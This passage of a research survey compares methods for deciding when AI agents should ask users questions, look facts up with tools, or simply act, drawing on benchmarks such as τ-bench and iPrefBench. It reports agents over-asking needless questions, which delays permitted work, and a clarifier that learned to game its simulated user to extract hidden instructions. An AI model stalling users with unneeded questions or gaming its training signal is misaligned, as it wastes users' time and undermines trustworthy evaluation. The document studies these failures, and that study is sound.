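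| Something the agent asked the user but could have looked up | 645 | 3.4% | World |
| What a policy allows | 596 | 3.1% | World |
| Whether part of the request is still undone | 38 | 0.2% | World |

Uncertainty about the environment accounts for 89.1% of the steps, and uncertainty about the user's goal accounts for 10.9%. The developers conclude that clarifying questions address only a small part of the problem.

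The count probably understates how often an agent has to ask. In one example from the largest class, an airline agent at the start of a conversation has neither the customer's ID nor the reservation number. It can find the reservation in the customer's profile, but it needs the ID to open the profile, and only the customer can provide that. The classification has no category for facts held by the user, and this one was counted as uncertainty about the environment.

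About 28% of the steps concern the agent's own work rather than a missing fact. In one, the agent calculated a total of $255 when the tool results gave $305. A preference may also need only one question while an order needs several lookups, so the share of steps doesn't show which kind of uncertainty causes more failures. The 645 needless questions are clearer evidence because they are direct cases of over-asking. However, the published examples all come from GPT-4o, and newer agents may ask fewer needless questions.

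The PROUR experiments kept the tasks the same and varied the help the agent received. They did not vary intent uncertainty and environmental uncertainty separately.

### Disagreement between readings and doubt within them

PROUR estimates the two kinds of uncertainty from a language model's predictions about the agent's next action. In the main tests, this model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The model writes five plausible interpretations of the user's goal and proposes four next actions for each. PROUR pools these actions, removes duplicates, and has the model calculate the probability of every action in the pool under each interpretation. This takes 30 model calls per step.

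The calculation uses entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more actions. If *pₖ* gives the probabilities of the actions *a* under reading *k*, and there are *K* readings, then:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

$$\text{user-side} = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k) \qquad\quad \text{world-side} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

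User-side uncertainty measures how much predictions of what to do next differ between readings. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy within the readings. That average entropy is the world-side uncertainty.

Suppose the traveler who wants "a later one" could mean this evening's flight or tomorrow morning's, and the agent would be certain which to book if it knew which she meant. Averaging the predictions for the two readings gives each booking a probability of 1/2, so the total entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693. The entropy within each reading is 0, so all 0.693 is user-side uncertainty and the agent should ask her.

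Now suppose that under both readings the agent is evenly split between changing her ticket and telling her that the fare forbids it. The averaged prediction again has an entropy of 0.693, so the total alone doesn't distinguish this case from the previous one. But the prediction under each reading also has an entropy of 0.693, so user-side uncertainty is 0 and world-side uncertainty is 0.693. The agent should therefore look up the fare rule.

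PROUR asks the user if user-side uncertainty is above 0.25. Otherwise, it checks with tools if world-side uncertainty is above 0.20, and proceeds if it isn't. The developers chose these thresholds because they best matched the labels on 240 retail steps. Both thresholds are low. If four of five readings make one action certain and the fifth makes a different action certain, user-side uncertainty is already 0.50. A world-side score of 0.20 corresponds to being about 95% sure of one action and 5% sure of another. As with the two-score method, the thresholds don't depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

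It makes sense to resolve uncertainty about the user's goal first, because the goal determines which facts matter. The agent gains nothing from checking the rules for a flight the traveler doesn't want. Sometimes a lookup should still come before a question, as with the fare rule in the earlier flight example. PROUR allows for this because it compares next actions, so if every reading of the request calls for the same lookup, the agent makes it without asking first. PROUR asks too early only when the readings already point to different actions and a lookup would have ruled some of them out.

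### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

After PROUR chooses a source, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the question or decides that none is needed. This model is the only part of the system that the developers trained. They adapted their training method from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to ask clarifying questions but not to check facts.

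Their clarifier reads the record after each tool call and may put one question to the user. Its reward is the rise in how probable the model finds the user's true goal once it has seen the answer:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\ln P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \ln P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

Here *G\** is the goal, written as *L* tokens (words or pieces of words), *x* is the record so far, and *Q* and *A* are the question and answer. Dividing by *L* keeps longer goals from producing larger rewards.

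In one example, a customer named Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. When the clarifier asked how she wanted to pay, she gave the gift card's number. The average log-probability of her goal rose from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, meaning the probability per token nearly doubled. When the clarifier asked whether she still wanted the gray sneakers, which she had already said she did, the reward was −0.05. The reward for asking nothing is 0, so the clarifier learns to avoid redundant questions without a separate penalty.

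This training also depends on how the simulated user answers. In early experiments, the clarifier learned to ask whether there was any additional information, and the cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden instructions. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a stricter simulated user that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

Training reduced the clarifier's questions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. With the clarifier's help, an agent built on Qwen3-8B solved 17.8% of τ-bench tasks, averaged over the retail and airline domains, compared with 15.4% alone. The average gain across five agents was 3.7 percentage points. Training the clarifier with rewards for questions that another language model judged good worked equally well on retail tasks, but success on airline tasks fell to 8%, from 14.3% without a clarifier.

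The same agent solved only 18% of the tasks even when the simulated user stated everything in the first message. Uncertainty about the user's goal therefore accounted for few of its failures, which supports the PROUR developers' view that asking the user isn't enough. But the result doesn't show whether the agent lacked facts about the environment in the 82% of tasks it failed, or had them and used them badly.

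The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent could have found the answer itself. If Olivia's gift card number is in her account, a question that gets it from her still earns 0.65. The clarifier is prompted not to ask for data that tools can retrieve, but it sometimes does. In a case that Deng and colleagues present as a success, a customer said that travel insurance was "already added but not showing". The clarifier asked whether the reservation had insurance, and the agent then opened the reservation and saw that it didn't.

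PROUR keeps this reward for questions to the user, but rewards a check if its result makes the correct next action more probable. A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, called the verifier, answers questions such as "Is basic-economy exchangeable under current policy?" It can use only read-only tools. It must support its answer with a tool result, a calculation or a quotation from the policy, or else reply that the evidence is insufficient.

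### Results on customer-service tasks

In the main tests, the developers used Qwen3-8B for every role except writing the questions. They also tested versions of PROUR that could only ask the user or only check with tools, and one that prompted Qwen3-8B to choose between asking, checking and proceeding directly, without the entropy calculation. They then repeated all the tests on τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark with corrected tasks and a telecom domain, without retraining or changing the thresholds.

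Among the earlier methods in the table, Ask-before-Plan predicts whether it needs clarification before it plans, and VerifiAgent checks its work with tools. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Method | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | τ-bench average | τ³-bench retail | τ³-bench airline | τ³-bench telecom | τ³-bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.40 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 16.98 |
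| Information-gain clarifier | 21.7 | 24.0 | 22.85 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 24.27 |
| Ask-before-Plan | 23.2 | 24.0 | 23.60 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 21.9 | 26.17 |
| VerifiAgent | 19.1 | 26.0 | 22.57 | 26.3 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 27.23 |
| PROUR, asking only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.15 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 20.2 | 24.83 |
| PROUR, checking only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 22.85 | 25.4 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 26.27 |
| Choice made by prompt | 23.5 | 28.0 | 25.75 | 21.9 | 36.0 | 21.1 | 26.33 |
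| PROUR | 27.0 | 29.3 | 28.17 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 29.00 |

PROUR had the highest average on both benchmarks. On τ-bench, it solved 28.17% of tasks, compared with 17.40% for the agent alone and 23.60% for Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method. (SAGE-Agent, which Suri and colleagues designed only to ask the user, reached 21.13%.)

PROUR also needed fewer steps per task, 21.3 instead of 28.9, though this count excludes the 30 model calls behind each decision. A task took 697 seconds on average. When the developers limited the uncertainty calculation to 16 uses per task, the time fell to 559 seconds and success rose slightly to 29.42%. Running the calculation only at every fourth step reduced success to 23%.

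On τ-bench's retail tasks, the version that could only ask the user scored 24.3%, while the version that could only check with tools scored 15.7%, slightly worse than with no help at all. On airline tasks, checking scored higher than asking (30.0% versus 26.0%). The developers take this as evidence that an agent should choose between the sources instead of always using the same one.

However, the reversal did not recur on τ³-bench, where asking and checking did about equally well on retail tasks and exactly equally well on airline tasks. The simple prompt beat PROUR on the airline tasks by 6 points, but that is only three tasks in 50. Many of the τ-bench differences are also small. For example, PROUR's lead over asking alone on retail tasks is about three tasks in 115. Results also depend on the set-up. The information-gain clarifier raised a Qwen3-8B agent's success rate by 5.5 points in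 these tests, but by 2.4 points in Deng and colleagues' own.

None of the versions of PROUR fully removes a source of information, because the agent can still question the customer or call a lookup tool in its ordinary turns. The "checking only" version therefore adds checks to an agent that can already ask questions.

Stronger agents improved substantially, with success rising from 25.19% to 40.25% for Qwen3-32B and from 37.12% to 48.20% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of this improvement did not require training the question writer, since an untrained Qwen3-8B in the same role raised the two agents to 38.65% and 46.90%.

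The uncertainty calculation in these runs apparently still used Qwen3-8B. If so, PROUR used a small model's uncertainty to decide when a much stronger agent should stop. The extra questions and checks still helped, perhaps by providing a second look at the work, much as a second agent helped with the shortened SWE-bench reports. But the gain can't show that the stronger agents had identified which kind of uncertainty they faced.

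### How accurately PROUR sorts the steps

A more direct test is whether PROUR chooses the right source at a given step. The developers compared its choices with labels for 240 airline steps that they had not used to set the thresholds. PROUR's F1 score, averaged over the three choices, was 74.0%, compared with 54.2% for the simple prompt. Calculating uncertainty from predicted actions therefore worked much better than having the same model choose directly. This is the best evidence that the two entropy scores contain useful information about which source to consult.

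On the 240 retail steps that the developers used to set the thresholds, PROUR's F1 was 0.683 for asking, 0.760 for checking and 0.700 for proceeding. These scores imply that it sorted between 70% and 74% of the steps correctly. Sixty of the steps called for a question to the user. If PROUR also asked 60 times, an F1 of 0.683 means that 41 of its questions were needed and 19 were not, and that it missed 19 steps where it should have asked. F1 counts all such misses the same, whether the agent mixed up the two sources of uncertainty by sending a preference to the verifier or proceeded without detecting the preference at all.

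A more serious problem is that the labeling rules count a missing email address, zip code or order number as something to check, even when the agent's next step would be to ask the customer for it. The stated reason is that "the assistant is asking for a concrete fact". GPT-5.5 assigned the labels using these rules, and the developers then corrected its labels. PROUR therefore gets credit for sending such a gap to the verifier, which may have no way to fill it. The rules also label yes-or-no questions as questions for the user, and these could include permission requests. The 74.0% mainly measures how well PROUR separates preferences from facts. When the user holds the missing fact, this differs from separating what to ask the user from what to check with tools.

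### What the entropy scores may be measuring

The developers call disagreement between readings aleatoric uncertainty and the remainder epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already split uncertainty this way for single questions. For "Who is the president of this country?", the method generates clarifications that name different countries and measures how much the answers differ, which Hou, Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of ambiguity. The remainder can be interpreted as the model's lack of knowledge only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they warn that even then this interpretation "diverges from the traditional definition".

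Even under a single reading of the request, an agent can be uncertain about what to do for reasons that no lookup would resolve. τ-bench gives the agent its whole policy at the start, so a weak model may split its probability between two actions because it misunderstands a rule it has already seen. A strong model may give a probability of 1/2 to opening each of two orders first. World-side uncertainty is then 0.693, far above the threshold, even though the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

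The opposite mistake is also possible, because PROUR lets the agent proceed when the model is sure of a false belief and its entropy is therefore zero. The look-or-ask standard would require someone to have verified the belief. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that noisy tools and changing environments add uncertainty that a model can't estimate by introspection. In their experiments with four models, agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. PROUR calculates its scores from predicted actions rather than stated confidence, but those predictions also come from a model.

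PROUR's results suggest that its scores depend heavily on the model. When the developers used GLM-4-32B both to run the agent and to calculate the scores, the thresholds that best fit the same labeled steps were 0.20 for the user-side score and 0.08 for the world-side score. The agent solved 37.00% of tasks with these thresholds, 33.26% with the thresholds for Qwen3-8B, and 16.13% without PROUR. The same facts were missing from the labeled steps with either model, yet a world-side score of 0.15 would lead to a check with only one of them.

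The user-side score has a different weakness because its five readings may not include what the user wants. If the model gives a 20% probability to the reading that the traveler means tomorrow morning, five independent samples will all miss it 33% of the time. At a probability of 10%, they will all miss it 59% of the time. When this happens, PROUR detects no disagreement, but the agent should still ask, because both probabilities are well above the 5% at which a question became worthwhile in the flight example. Kirchhof and colleagues note that even the task may be unclear at the start of a conversation, which makes a complete set of readings harder to produce.

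Hou and colleagues measured how much the choice of readings matters, using a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. When a language model wrote the clarifications, an ambiguous question had a higher disagreement score than an unambiguous one in 71.7% of pairs. With the correct clarifications, written by people, this rose to 89.8%.

Vague readings of the user's goal can also cause PROUR to treat uncertainty about the goal as uncertainty about the environment. PROUR prompts the model to infer the goal without assuming information that the user hasn't given. A model that follows this closely might write five versions of "I want to move my flight to a later one". Every reading would then leave open the choice between the evening flight and tomorrow morning's, so the user-side score would be 0 and the world-side score could be as high as 0.693. PROUR would send the question of which flight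 the traveler prefers to the verifier, which can't determine the answer. PROUR also counts all replies to the user as a single action, so readings that call for different replies can appear to agree.

Over the first 16 steps of a task, the average user-side score fell from about 0.32 to 0.03, mostly early on, while the world-side score fell more gradually, from 0.26 to 0.08. This is consistent with PROUR settling the goal first and then collecting facts. But PROUR is designed to ask first, and both scores could also fall because fewer sensible actions remain near the end of a conversation.

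The strongest agent in these tests failed more than half of the tasks, and the Qwen3-8B agent failed more than 70%. Agents that fail this often have a lot to gain from any extra check. In the reservation experiment, the three newest models checked with tools first and then asked the user, without a separate system to choose between the two. PROUR's developers did not test it with models of that class, where it would have fewer mistakes to correct and each needless question would matter more.

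## Missing preferences that need not be asked about

Suppose a traveler hasn't said whether she wants an aisle or a window seat. If her flight has only one seat left, her answer would change nothing, so the agent can book without asking. If the plane is half empty but she chose the aisle on each of her last twenty flights, the agent can probably infer her preference from those bookings. In both cases, asking would take up her time for little or no benefit.

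PROUR partly covers the single-seat case, because its user-side score is zero when every reading of a request leads to the same next action. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) state this idea as an exact rule and test whether models follow it without a system like PROUR.

### When no answer would change the action

The rule considers every preference the user might have, given what she has said so far:

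$$R = \bigcap_{p \in P} \Gamma(p)$$

Here *P* is the set of possible preferences, and Γ(*p*) is the set of actions that would be acceptable if *p* were her true preference. *R* is therefore the set of actions that are acceptable whatever her preference.

If *R* contains any action, the agent should take one. If *R* is empty but each possible preference has some acceptable action, the agent should ask the question that distinguishes those preferences. If the user's requirements rule out every action, learning more about her preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the smallest change to the requirements that makes an action possible.

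In an example from the paper, four people rank four apartments from 1 (best) to 4.

| Apartment | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Worst rank | Rent | Commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9,500 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 39 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10,000 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7,000 | 52 |

The household wants the apartment whose worst rank is best. This is Apartment 1, the only one that nobody ranks last.

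Now suppose Resident 1 hasn't said whether she prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3. They are her second and third choices in some order, so Apartment 1 is still the only one that nobody ranks last, and the agent should choose it without asking. If the missing comparison is between Apartments 1 and 2, however, one of them is her last choice and the household should take the other, so the agent has to ask her which she prefers.

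The household might also have left out how to combine the rankings. Adding up the ranks and counting first choices both put Apartment 4 first, so an agent that knows the household meant one of these two methods can act without asking which.

Requirements can make preferences irrelevant too. If the household will pay at most 10,000 and commute for at most 18 minutes, only Apartment 3 qualifies. If it will pay at most 7,000 with the same commute limit, no apartment qualifies. The agent could then propose raising the rent limit to 10,000, which would allow Apartment 3, or the commute limit to 52 minutes, which would allow Apartment 4. Either proposal counts as correct, although only the household knows which limit it would rather raise.

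When one action is best under every possible preference, the rule is consistent with Good's theorem. In other cases, like the look-or-ask standard, it does not account for how likely a mistake is or how much harm the mistake would do.

### Why models ask when they could act

Li, Lin and colleagues tested models on 4,320 prompts in 2,160 matched pairs. Besides choosing apartments, the tasks involve scheduling meetings, assigning objects to people, and pairing members of two groups so that no two would rather have each other than their partners. Both tasks in a pair leave open the same kind of thing, such as a preference, but the model should act in only one of them. In the pairs with a missing preference or method, uncertainty about the user's intent mattered in one task but not the other. The models had no tools and the prompts contained every relevant fact, so there was no environmental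 uncertainty that a lookup could resolve.

GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.56% of pairs. An agent that always acted would get 50% of tasks and 0% of pairs right. Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted. It made errors in 14% of those tasks, compared with less than 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a changed requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should simply have acted.

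Most of Astra's 303 errors had little to do with missing preferences, though together they look like a strong tendency to over-ask. Judging from the published scores, 131 came in tasks whose requirements could be met as they stood, 123 in tasks that didn't specify how to combine rankings, and only 49 in tasks with a missing preference. Those 49 were 7% of the missing-preference tasks where Astra should have acted.

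Some of the errors were probably mistakes in calculation. To act, the model has to find an option that works in every case, and a model that fails to find one may conclude that none exists. Astra got both members right in 96% of the apartment pairs, where it had only a few options to check. When it had to assign objects to people, which can be done in many more ways, it got both right in 63% of pairs.

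Two smaller experiments with Claude Sonnet 5 support this explanation. In one, the model had to match two groups. When the tasks were already solvable, it proposed changing the requirements in 5% to 10% of the smallest tasks and 95% to 100% of the larger ones. The other experiment removed most of the calculation by listing the acceptable actions for every possible case. Claude then answered correctly in all 240 tasks that needed a question and 211 of the 240 that didn't. All 29 errors were among 30 tasks in which several actions were acceptable in every case, and Claude asked for a preference instead of choosing one.

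### The effect of the answer format

Astra did much better when the prompt explicitly described the answer format. On a separate set of 540 pairs, it got both members right in 76.67% of pairs with the original prompts and in 98.33% with the description added. The researchers had matched the pairs so that certain simple features, such as the number of acceptable options in each case, couldn't reveal whether to ask.

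The original prompts already listed the four possible decisions and asked for a structured reply, but described the parts of that reply loosely. The added text specified, for example, that a question about a preference must name the person and the two options to compare. It gave no new information about the task. Most of the improvement came in pairs with a missing preference, where Astra's correct pairs rose from 79 to 176 out of 180.

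Having to name two options may have made the model work out which comparison mattered. Another experiment, on half of the original tasks, gives some support for this. The explicit format alone raised Astra's pair accuracy only from 85.74% to 89.17%. Also asking for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, makes the model do part of the necessary calculation, and accuracy rose to 95.19% with this request.

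In another change of format, the models chose from four ready-made answers instead of writing their own. Astra's pair accuracy rose from 89.44% to 95.19%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 81.67% to 67.04%. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly failed to act in 174 of 540 tasks, up from 89. Reminding the models that they could ask when necessary made little difference.

It is therefore hard to say that a model has a fixed tendency to ask. In more than half of the separate pairs, Astra seemed unable to tell which missing preferences mattered when it was given the original prompts, but it nearly always could with a clearer format. Matched pairs don't prevent this effect, because both members of a pair use the same format. Comparisons between models are more convincing if they hold across several formats, especially since Trinh and colleagues found that the software around a coding agent also changes how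 often it asks.

Strict formats can also distort the results. In another test, models had to ask a question or propose a change, receive an answer and then act. Astra completed 99% of these tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1%, because in 501 of 540 cases Gemini put formatting marks around its first reply and the scoring program rejected the reply. The difference in scores is therefore almost no evidence of which model was better at choosing when to ask.

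### Answers in the user's history

An agent may also be able to infer the answer to a question from the user's past behavior instead of asking. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), of Ohio State University and Apple, test this in *iPrefBench*. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, which belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery. It receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as restaurant bookings, payments and workouts, and can ask a simulated user questions.

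The 130 tasks omit some details that the agent can infer from the log and others that only the user can supply. If Jordan writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow," the log shows which restaurant, but not the time or the size of the party. Reviewers checked where each missing detail could be found. When possible, they also chose answers that differed from the app's pre-filled value, so that an agent would seldom succeed by accepting the default.

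Recall is the share of details known only to the user that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that asked for such a detail for the first time. A message that asks for three things counts as three requests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Correct details: inferable | Correct details: user only | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
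| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Even the best model asked for only about 44% of the details it couldn't have known, so the agents asked too little, as in the coding tests. Between 23% and 40% of the models' requests were also needless or repeated. The prompt had told them to rely first on what they knew about the user, and to ask if they couldn't confidently settle a detail that mattered.

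In some failures, the agent never noticed that it had a choice to make. One agent, asked to book a round trip for a few days, accepted the dates the app had filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed the gap and guessed. One agent, asked to order a ride for Jordan "with friends," assumed a group of at most four and booked a car with one seat too few. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking before it settled on a guess.

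Ning and colleagues also instructed two models to review the task and the log and ask their questions before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0% and its share of tasks solved rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. These scores imply that its needless or repeated requests increased from about 19 to 130, or one per task. The instruction made the model ask more but did little to help it choose what to ask about.

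### When the environment holds evidence of intent

Which restaurant Jordan means is a question about intent, but the booking records contain evidence of the answer. Similarly, many unstated requirements in the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues analyzed could be determined from project files. An agent therefore shouldn't ask about missing information just because it concerns the user's wishes.

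One experiment in iPrefBench varied how much of the log the agents received while keeping the requests the same. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right without any history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events from the log. It did no better with the full log. As the agents received more history, they asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. They stopped asking about some of the details they could infer from the log, which is good evidence that where an answer can be found affects whether they ask for it.

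However, more history also made Qwen ask for fewer of the details that only the user could supply. Its recall on these fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Su and Cardie found a similar effect when they gave models retrieved passages along with ambiguous questions. In both cases, the added information seems to have led models to skip some questions that it didn't answer.

A record shows only what the user did before, so the agent must also judge whether the user still wants the same thing. In one task, Jordan asks the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout." The log contains many morning runs, but over the past month Jordan has switched to cycling. One agent found the old pattern and started recording a run. On the ten tasks where the user's preference had changed, agents generally got fewer of the user's choices right than on the benchmark as a whole.

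The agent in the workout example didn't need to ask, because it could have read the more recent entries. A question would make sense if the evidence were mixed, say if Jordan had cycled three times in the past week after years of running. iPrefBench doesn't cover this situation, because reviewers changed the log wherever it did not support a clear preference. Real histories are less clear, so a question that would count as needless in iPrefBench might be a sensible way to check whether an old habit still holds.

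Agents asked 2.3 times as often in the 13 tasks where the user's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to notice an obstacle on the screen more readily than a detail missing from a request. Some still failed to ask. One agent tried ten different searches when Jordan wanted the same ribeye steak as in an earlier order and the store had none. Jordan would have accepted a New York strip from another store. Under the shared-action rule, the agent should have proposed such a change once it knew the original request was impossible.

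### Questions about the wrong thing

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents that asked questions were asking for information the user had left out. They gave 74 web tasks to simulated users with different backgrounds, who each rewrote the request in their own words. For example, a retired person with little technical knowledge might leave out a website's name or add a budget. The study varied the users but not the tasks or websites, so it doesn't test whether agents distinguish uncertainty about the user's goal from uncertainty about the environment.

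Nine models completed 68.9% of the original requirements on average, but only 44.1% when the simulated users made the requests. The models asked 609 questions, or roughly 0.2 per run, and only 24% of these were about a requirement the user had omitted.

When GPT-6 Astra was then required to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so the questions didn't help. One reason is that omissions caused only a minority of the losses. Among the runs that scored lower than with the original request, 17.1% lost points solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user asked for but still got something wrong.

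A needless question can even lower the score. When the simulated user passed on the original instructions unchanged, forcing Astra to ask a question reduced its success on tasks such as sending an email or ordering food from 58.3% to 47.2%, or four tasks out of 36. The simulated user had answered with conditions not in those instructions. The drop may exaggerate the harm, because the automatic check used only the original instructions and would mark an agent down for following a new condition that the user really wanted.

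Giving Astra a profile of each user, with attributes such as age, income and patience, also didn't help much. Its score on tasks that involved finding information fell by 2.7 percentage points. Its score on the other tasks rose by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. A general profile rarely contains the detail missing from a particular request, whereas Jordan's log contained bookings that the agent could reuse.

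### Learning how often a user wants to be asked

Sometimes a user wants the agent to check with her even when it already has the information it needs. In one PersonaCUABench task, an older user asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before it sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending anything, and the user gave it the highest satisfaction rating, but the automatic check marked the task as failed. In 11.2% of the runs that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to.

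Other users would find such a pause annoying. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can learn these preferences over time. It uses four simulated users based on television characters, with their names and workplaces changed. Each has 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, including how much it does on its own and how it asks for missing information. Of the 56 preferences, 18 differ between work and private life. For example, someone may let an assistant act freely at work but want to approve any message to her family.

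Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over a simulated four months, and five of the user's preferences change after something the assistant does. For instance, a user might begin to require confirmation after the assistant sends a message too early. The study varies what the user wants from the assistant, and the assistant's main evidence about this is its memory of earlier sessions.

An assistant can't easily guess these preferences from a description of the user. A language model that saw the anonymized profiles predicted 46.4% of the settings, compared with 45.2% by chance. Systems that searched past sessions did no better at choosing the right setting than an assistant without memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong, such as using a work rule in the user's private life. Even when the correct preference was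 available, the models' default behavior was hard to override.

The test is harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the simulated users reveal their preferences only through their reactions. A real user can tell an assistant to stop asking about small purchases. The assistant would still have to remember whether that instruction applies at work, at home or both, and notice if the user later changes her mind.
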